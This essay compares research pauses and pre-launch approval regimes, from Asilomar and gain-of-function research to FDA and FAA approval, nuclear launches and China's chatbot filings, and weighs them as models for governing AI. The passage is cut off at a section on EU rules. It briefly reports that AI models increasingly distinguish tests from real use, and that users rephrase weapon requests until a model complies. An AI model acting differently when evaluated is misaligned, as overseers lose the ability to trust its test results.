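- *Moderate risk* required filters, gloves and negative air pressure, along with bacteria and carrier DNA that multiply poorly outside a laboratory.
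- *High risk* meant a facility behind air locks, with treated waste, showers at the exit and rigorously tested hosts.

The participants left some experiments on hold because no existing facility seemed good enough to do them in. These experiments involved DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, toxin genes, and large cultures that could make harmful products. The organisers called the risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down. They wrote that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more.

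The 1974 letter allowed the pause to end once the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate means of stopping their spread. In February 1975 the hazards were still mostly unknown. The Asilomar organisers conceded that they knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help them survive. The pause therefore ended on the basis of containment, although the weakened bacteria that were supposed to provide most of the safety were still being developed. Under a strict reading of the letter, the pause might have lasted for years.

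In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that turned the conference's scheme into rules, with four levels of physical containment and a list of experiments that its grantees could not do. Compliance had been voluntary, but laboratories now had to follow the rules to get NIH grants. It remained voluntary for companies. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to companies but passed none.

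NIH then relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated. In June 1977, infectious-disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly turn into an epidemic pathogen. NIH loosened its requirements in January 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments were exempt. Institutions that NIH supports must still follow the guidelines as a condition of each award (NIH (2026)). In August 2026, nearly 50 years after introducing the guidelines, the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

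### Did Asilomar succeed?

On the record, the pause looks like a success. It lasted seven months, scientists apparently kept it, and the rules that followed became looser as fears shrank. No epidemic has come from the kind of recombinant DNA work the letter described. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* treats the meeting as a watershed in regulation but notes that its broader implications remain controversial.

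Some scientists think the whole exercise was unnecessary. James Watson, who signed the letter, later publicly regretted raising the alarm. If the hazard was never real, the precautions prevented nothing and slowed research for several years. But this argument relies on knowledge that biologists gained after 1975, when the decision had already been made, and some of that knowledge came from safety studies that the pause had prompted.

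Other critics think the scientists kept too much of the decision for themselves. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Residents near the laboratories also had no say. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A panel of local citizens, none of them experts in the field, studied the matter for months and recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. The episode suggests that the wider public could have taken part at Asilomar without stopping the research.

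The most important objection to copying Asilomar is that hardly anyone involved stood to lose money. In 1975 the participants could write that the techniques had no practical application yet. Most of them worked at universities on public grants and lost perhaps a publication to the seven-month delay. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts them with AI companies, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

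Commercial interest in the technique soon followed. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on it in the names of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both signatories of the letter. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of recombinant DNA. The same eleven people probably could not have agreed on the letter two years later. Berg seems to have shared this view. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at public institutions to settle such questions early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

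### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 influenza has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In late 2011, the public learned that two NIH-funded teams had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details of the work.

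Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, defended the research with two colleagues in a newspaper article that December. He argued that a pandemic is more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, so learning what to look for is worth some risk. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such work, answers in *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the experiments. He adds that the research could not have predicted the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus.

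On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or do further experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, but they would continue to assess strains that emerged in nature. They wanted to give governments time to review their rules and themselves time to explain the benefits of the work.

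The pause was meant to last sixty days, but in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended a longer one, and the researchers extended it without setting a new end date. Meanwhile the advisory board reversed its position, and the two disputed papers appeared in full in May and June. The pause delayed follow-up experiments but did not prevent publication of the results that had caused the alarm.

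The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013. They said that it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others, and that work could resume wherever the government had decided the conditions for it. They asked colleagues in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, to wait for the US government to do the same. The US health department published its criteria for funding such experiments the next month.

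Like the 1974 pause, this one was voluntary and could not bind a laboratory that refused to join. But the researchers also asked governments for rules, and several governments controlled their budgets. The people who wanted to do the experiments still decided when the pause had achieved enough. That gave critics a reason to doubt their judgement, although the group also asked American colleagues to keep waiting, which shows that it was not simply impatient.

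### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

A series of accidents at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

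On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. They asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

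When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told The New York Times that it had halted 21 projects. NIH let ten of them resume during the three-year pause, five on influenza and five on MERS. The high rate of exemptions suggests that the pause initially covered a good deal of work that officials did not consider dangerous once they reviewed it. MERS was causing outbreaks at the time, and scientists complained that the pause was delaying research on treatments.

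It was not always clear whether the pause covered a project. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, whether its plans fell under the pause. NIH accepted EcoHealth's argument that they did not, on condition that it report any unexpected growth in the viruses. The health department's inspector general later criticised how NIH and EcoHealth had handled the monitoring. A rule about what an experiment "could reasonably be expected" to produce depends heavily on the forecasts of the people proposing the experiment.

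The government had promised to use the time for an assessment, which NIH commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The report took about a year and ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon analyzed the benefits separately from the risks and left it to others to weigh the two. Wain-Hobson complains that the report dealt mainly with biological risks and that nobody ever weighed these against the claimed benefits. In May 2016 the biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

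The White House issued guidance for such oversight in January 2017. The health department adopted a matching framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. From then on, a departmental panel had to review any proposed research likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic before the department would fund it. This prior approval for public funding applied to any pathogen of that kind, while the pause had covered only three groups of viruses.

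*Science* reported in early 2019 that the panel had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The department had not published the reviews or named the reviewers. The pause had led to a permanent review system, but outsiders had little way to check how well it worked.

### The executive order of May 2025

The dispute revived after COVID-19, which some people attribute to a laboratory accident and others to infected animals. A broader 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy.

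The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. It defined this research by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. It also ended federal support for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", including China, and in countries with inadequate oversight.

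NIH told institutions on 18 June 2025 to review all their projects by the end of the month (Elliott, 2025). This put 40 projects on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* ("New US rules on high-risk pathogen research stir dispute among scientists") on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The order set three main deadlines, and the government missed at least two of them by a wide margin.

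| Required by the order | Due | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 90 days (3 August 2025) | A screening policy came out on 5 November 2026 |
| A new policy on dangerous research | 120 days (2 September 2025) | Dated 20 July 2026, published 28 July |
| A strategy for research without federal money, with a proposal for any new law it needed | 180 days (1 November 2025) | In July 2026 a working group was still to explore the options |

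The order had tied the suspension to the new policy's completion, but the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues the suspension until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period and confirms that flagged projects remain paused. News coverage from October 2026 onwards mentions neither new guidance nor an end to the suspension, though agencies may have acted without attracting notice.

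The policy permanently bars federal money for experiments that aim for any of the seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) welcomes the policy and interprets it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which the previous system had approved.

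Research that only *could potentially* lead to one of the outcomes may go ahead once the review body confirms it falls outside the ban. The body should answer within 90 days where practicable, but a project cannot start just because the answer is late. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country or institution of concern.

Much therefore depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of a result and a result that "could potentially" occur. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. Others told Infection Control Today, in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), that it could leave the country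 less prepared for outbreaks. Researchers have good reason to be timid, since a violation can cost an institution its current federal funding and bar it from new life-science grants for up to five years.

### The reach of consent and of money

The two pauses that scientists imposed on themselves lasted seven months and one year. The government's 2014 pause lasted more than three years, and the 2025 suspension was still in force fourteen months after the order. One likely reason is that scientists who stop their own work want to resume it, so they press for the conditions that would let them, while officials lose little when a deadline passes. The same eagerness makes scientists less reliable judges of when it is safe to restart.

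Researchers in different countries can agree to a voluntary pause, as they did in 1974 and 2012, but only if they already know and largely trust one another. Funding conditions can also restrict researchers who don't agree, within limits. Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes federal life-science funds must also report risky research that it pays for from other sources. The policy only strongly encourages companies and private institutes with no federal funding to follow the same procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

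The DNA screening policy of November 2026 is meant to control the materials instead. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who have to verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The rules are phased in over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ["US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"]). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money.

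DNA suppliers could in principle screen every customer, including those no grant agency can reach, but the policy places its obligation on federally funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will screen everyone anyway. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should require them to, using existing legislative text. Such a law would apply only in the United States, as Gronvall points out, and machines already in laboratories would remain in use.

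## Approval before launch for medicines, aircraft and nuclear payloads in space

Approval laws apply to everyone in a market, whereas the pauses on biological research applied only to people who agreed to them or took public money. In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or fly passengers in a new type of airliner without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regardless of who paid for the work. A much smaller and older regime, which a presidential memorandum updated in 2019, covers rockets that carry radioactive material.

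| | Drug trial | Drug sale | Aircraft design | Nuclear payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | FDA | FDA | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Agency head, the president or the transport secretary |
| Coverage | Unapproved drugs given to people | New drugs | New and changed designs | Radioisotope generators, heaters and reactors |
| Trigger | Developer's filing | Application to sell | Application for a certificate | Plan to launch |
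| Length of review | 30 days | Target of 6 or 10 months after a 60-day check | As long as the evidence takes | No set period |
| If nobody answers | The trial may start | No sale | No certificate | No launch |
| Exemptions | Some studies of drugs already on sale | Access for some seriously ill patients | Experimental flights | None, but secrecy can limit who reviews |
| What the applicant must show | No unreasonable risk to volunteers | Benefits that outweigh the risks | Compliance with each design rule | The likelihood and size of radiation doses |

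### Medicines

American law generally forbids shipping an unapproved drug between states, so a developer needs an exemption to run a clinical trial. To get one, it files an investigational new drug application with animal test results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. FDA's review is a notice-and-wait process. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

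The FDA can hold a first trial if the filing contains too little information to judge the risk, so developers gain little by filing the bare minimum. FDA staff still have to read the filing within 30 days.

A clinical hold takes effect immediately. When FDA drafted the rules, one commenter wanted holds to take effect only after the developer had exhausted its appeals, except where volunteers' safety or rights were at stake. In *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, FDA defended its procedures by citing the short time reviewers have to decide. Under FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), once a developer has fully answered the objections, the agency must reply to its request to lift the hold within another 30 days, though it may refuse. Emergency research on patients who cannot consent can never start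 just because FDA has not responded; it needs the agency's written authorisation first, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

Trials usually run in three phases. The first tests safety and dosage in perhaps 20 to 80 people, the second looks for an effect in up to a few hundred patients, and the third compares benefits and risks in several hundred to several thousand. The developer then applies to sell the drug and must show "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such studies, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one study plus confirmatory evidence.

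The FDA first takes 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. If the FDA misses that target, the company still can't sell the drug.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing this in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug before sale, and it also required proof that drugs work.

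Kelsey stopped the sale of thalidomide under the weaker rule, although people often cite the drug as the case for prior approval. She had the power to restart the 60-day clock and was stubborn enough to use it, but a busier reviewer might have let the time run out. Merrell had meanwhile given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which needed no permission at the time, and some 20,000 patients took it. The gap in the law was its exemption for research. A ban on deploying AI models can have a similar gap if it leaves out a company's internal use.

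### How aircraft get certified

The FAA certifies an aircraft's design (with a type certificate), the factory, and each aircraft built there. For the design, the manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules don't cover. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.

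For large airliners, FAA guidance asks that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than 300 years to reach a billion. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. A system that malfunctions whenever that sensor does will malfunction equally often. If the system malfunctions only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, the chance in any hour is

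(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/10,000,000,000

That is once in ten billion hours, well within the standard. The calculation fails if one cause can disable both sensors, or if the engineers have misjudged how dangerous the malfunction is.

The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than outsiders do, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

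### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a design from 1967, which let many unchanged parts meet older rules. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing rated a malfunction well below catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in a single activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel concluded in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about the system to assess it independently.

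On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already warned pilots how to respond, and it accepted the risk for the months that Boeing needed to rewrite the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

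China grounded the aircraft the next day, citing the similarity of the two crashes, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA told other authorities that day that the 737 MAX was airworthy. Singapore, Australia and Britain acted on 12 March, followed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for the whole bloc. Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flight paths were similar. The FAA had waited for evidence of a common fault before grounding the aircraft, while China and Europe wanted reassurance that there was none before letting it fly.

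| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to fly again | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Almost 33 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

The FAA required new software that compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and never overpowers a pilot pulling back on the controls. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and add an alert for when the sensors disagree. Airlines had to test the sensors, test-fly each stored aircraft, and train pilots in a simulator, an expense Boeing had promised to spare them.

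EASA stopped relying on the FAA's assessment and reviewed the 737 MAX's design itself. It let crews silence a false stall warning, restricted the autopilot in certain high-precision landings, and got Boeing to agree to work on more robust angle-of-attack readings. China separately required approved design changes, fully trained pilots, and clear findings about the crashes. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. The pandemic and the trade dispute with Washington probably caused some of this delay, though it is hard to tell how much.

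No international body ordered the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX or decided when it should end. The grounding worked because each country controls its own airspace and an airliner is hard to fly in undetected. American approval in November 2020 therefore did not by itself allow airlines to fly the plane to Paris. Countries have no comparable control over AI weights that anyone can download.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules, barring the FAA from delegating some findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed them itself. The FAA had taken back the final sign-off of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and it returned part of that work only in September 2025.

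### Nuclear payloads and NSPM-20

Some space probes carry plutonium-238, whose decay provides heat and electricity where sunlight is weak. Others may soon carry reactors. If the rocket explodes or falls back to Earth, it could expose people who had no part in the mission to radiation. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), which the White House published in August 2019 as *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, sorts launches into three tiers. It measures harm in rem, a unit of radiation dose. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* compares a dose of 5 to 25 rem to 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans.

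| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who authorises a government launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Radioactive sources up to 100,000 times the "A2 value" | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | Larger sources; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that someone receives 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor with uranium enriched below 20 per cent | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an outside review |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that someone receives more than 25 rem; or a reactor with any other fuel | The president; for civil missions the White House science director may decide |

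The A2 value is the most of a substance that international transport rules allow in a basic type of package. For plutonium-238, it is so low that Tier I ends at about 160 grams. NASA says its Dragonfly probe to Saturn's moon Titan will launch in 2028 with a plutonium generator. Generators of that model hold several kilograms, so Dragonfly belongs in at least Tier II. Commercial launches in every tier need a licence from the transport secretary.

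A separate set of safety guidelines applies to all tiers. The chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to between 0.025 and 5 rem should be at most 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for 5 to 25 rem and 1 in 100,000 for more than 25 rem. A mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem therefore meets the guidelines but still falls in Tier III. Planners need only "seek to ensure" these limits "as appropriate", so the limits are less strict than they look.

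NASA's administrator authorises NASA's own launches in Tiers I and II. As a check, an interagency board reviews the safety analysis for Tiers II and III and reports any gaps. The board does no analysis of its own and has no veto, and the sponsor can restrict which members take part on national security grounds. An AI company that decided on its own releases after an outside review would be in much the same position as NASA.

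NSPM-20 appears still to be in force. In April the White House (2026) told agencies to find efficiencies in launch approval, and treated its 2020 directive on space nuclear power, *Space Policy Directive 6*, as current policy. That directive cites NSPM-20 as having updated the launch process. In August the White House issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which revokes only a 2013 policy. It overrides earlier memoranda where they conflict with it, but it contains nothing about nuclear payloads.

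The tiers have yet to govern a reactor launch. The United States has launched only one reactor, SNAP-10A, in 1965, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. The next should be Space Reactor-1 Freedom, due to leave for Mars in late 2028. NASA (2026) finished a major design review for it in November. The reactor will use uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026), which suggests Tier II unless the analysis finds a high enough risk of a large dose. It will stay switched off until the craft has left Earth orbit, so a launch accident would scatter fresh uranium but not the far more radioactive fission products.

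### The argument over an FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, called for a rule requiring companies to prove to a federal regulator that their models are safe before releasing them, according to Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, and other journalists. He noted that satisfying the FDA can cost a drug company about a billion dollars, and thought AI should face at least such a procedure. According to Libnanews' *AI*, by November he was proposing an international authority, modelled on drug control, that would compare a model's expected benefits with its possible harms.

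In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* ("An 'FDA' for AI: is it a workable idea?"), the analyst Alan al-Qareh objected to drug-style approval for AI models. He argued that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, whereas a model is out of date in six months. In his view, an approved model would be obsolete by launch and lose to rivals from countries without such rules, and only the largest companies could afford to apply.

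Both men conflate the cost of the trials with the length of the review. Most of the ten years and the billion dollars is spent developing drugs and testing them in people, whereas many AI tests take days. The FDA's final review takes ten months, and its review of a trial filing takes 30 days, the same as the US review of AI models before release. Ten months is still longer than al-Qareh's six, so his objection holds against a review as long as the standard one for drug sales, but not against one shorter than six months. His worry about small companies is easier to address, by exempting models below some level of capability.

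Al-Qareh would instead make companies buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. But an insurer, like a regulator, needs an estimate of how often a model fails and how badly. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), doubted that anyone could supply one yet. They thought a simple application of approval would suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and many different parties contribute to the product. They expected better testing methods to remove some of these difficulties.

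AI has no measure like the rem, or test like the controlled trial, whose results most experts would accept. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a problem that does not arise with drugs. Supporters of approval can reply that medicine had no settled test at the start either. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962, but FDA did not define them in regulations until 1970. The legal requirement came first and pushed companies to develop the tests. However, the definition took eight years, and the products FDA was regulating changed slowly.

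A failure rate is easier to estimate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate under one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, which is feasible for software. But the result holds only for requests like the ones in the tests. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rephrasing the question until something works, and can then share the wording with others. Aviation's failure calculations have the same weakness when a single cause disables both sensors, but natural hazards such as storms are not deliberate attempts to exploit it.

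The product may also change after approval. Libnanews points out that a useful test has to fix the version and the conditions, since a model that only writes text can do less than one that acts through software. The older regimes have ways to handle change. A drug maker needs new approval for a major manufacturing change but may make some moderate changes 30 days after giving notice. Under NSPM-20, a mission can reuse an earlier safety analysis if it stays within the conditions that analysis covered, and only departures need new analysis. For medical devices that contain AI, FDA can approve a plan for future changes, which the maker may then carry out without applying again.

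All of these arrangements assume a stated use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety depends largely on context, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would put most defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters, and they oppose using licensing to keep powerful AI in few hands. Medicine functions with some of this uncertainty, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved purposes. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for such purposes. However, patients get those drugs through a doctor, while most people use AI models directly.

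The aviation model, which Amodei favours for AI, relies more on engineers checking a design part by part than on a single decisive trial. This would draw on AI companies' knowledge of their own systems, but regulators would probably have to delegate at least as much of the checking to them as the FAA did to Boeing, since few people outside the companies understand the newest models. The checks would also be harder to do well. An FAA engineer who had studied MCAS could have worked out how it would respond to a bad reading, but nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour from its weights in that way.

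## Launch controls in China and Europe

In China, the internet regulator approves chatbots before the public can use them. The European Union lets companies launch AI models without permission, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model or take it off the market. Italy's privacy regulator used an older data-protection law to act against two chatbots already in use, ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek's in 2025.

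| | China's filing system | EU AI Act | Italian orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The Cyberspace Administration of China | The developer at launch, the Commission afterwards | The data-protection authority |
| Coverage | Public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk" | One company's use of personal data from people in Italy |
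| Trigger | A plan to launch | Training computation above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | A data leak (ChatGPT); an unsatisfactory reply (DeepSeek) |
| Length | No fixed period | No waiting period | No end date |
| If nobody acts | The service stays closed to the public | The model stays on the market | The order stays in force |
| Exemptions | Internal use and research | Research, testing and development before launch | None |
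| Exit condition | A completed filing | None fixed in advance for a restricted model | A published list (ChatGPT); none (DeepSeek) |

### How a service gets filed in China

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that every provider of generative AI pass a security assessment before serving the public. The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), took effect that August and were narrower. Article 17 requires the assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The phrase comes from earlier Chinese rules on blogs, forums and chat groups, and in practice it covers most publicly available chatbots. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, the rules generally do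 not cover internal research or systems used only by a company's employees.

A company that developed or fine-tuned a model, or runs a copy of someone else's, needs a full filing before launch. A company whose app merely calls a model that has already been filed needs only to register the app with the regulator's local office.

For a full filing, the provider tests its service against a national standard or hires someone to do so. It then sends the results to the local office, along with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials there review the documents and try out the service before the national regulator decides. If the filing succeeds, the regulator publishes the service's name and filing number, and the provider must show users the model's name and the filing number.

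This step works in practice as prior approval, although its Chinese name, *beian*, means putting something on record. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it in the first group of services. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* also treats the assessment as a pivotal step in getting a product to market. The interim measures do not allow a provider to launch simply because officials have been slow to answer.

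By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had completed filings for 1,245 services, and local offices had registered 955 apps and functions, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Notice on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"). These are counts of services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. The total number of filed services was 988 at the end of June, so the regulator completed an average of just over two filings a day over the next four months. This suggests that prior approval need not halt launches and that most reviews are fairly standardised.

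Chinese officials pursue companies that skip the filing process. A national campaign against AI misuse in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other things. In Shanghai, the large platforms had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents by June of that year, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("China's key developments in AI governance in 2025"). The interim measures also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. China can block them because it already filters its internet traffic, whereas most countries would have to build a filtering system first.

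### What the Chinese tests measure

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), it lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine.

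The provider builds banks of questions meant to draw out these risks and then samples from them.

| What the provider tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | 90 per cent acceptable in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
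| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

The third test prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every awkward question. The questions a model must be willing to answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The provider also has to check its training data. At least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a manual check, and at least 98 per cent of a larger sample must pass a software check. The main question bank must be updated at least once a month.

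The standard tests what a model says far more than what it can do. It has no test of whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a pathogen or escape its operators' control. Some dangerous answers would fail under headings such as terrorism or harm to health, but the provider doesn't have to find out how much a determined expert could get from the model. Chinese developers may run such tests voluntarily, but a filing doesn't require them.

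The pass marks fit this purpose too. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions written to provoke them and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or factual errors, which each do limited damage, but it would be far too lenient for instructions on making a weapon, where one good answer can be enough.

The checking is only partly independent. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and each provider writes its own question bank. Local officials can try the service themselves, but after an important update the standard calls only for a new in-house assessment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given how hard companies compete and how quickly they replace models.

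China has built the administrative part of a launch control, with a filing process, a numbering system for services and penalties for evasion. The risks it covers are mostly about content. China could add tests of dangerous capabilities to the same process, but officials would need the expertise to judge the results, and reviews would probably take longer.

### European duties and the 10^25 threshold

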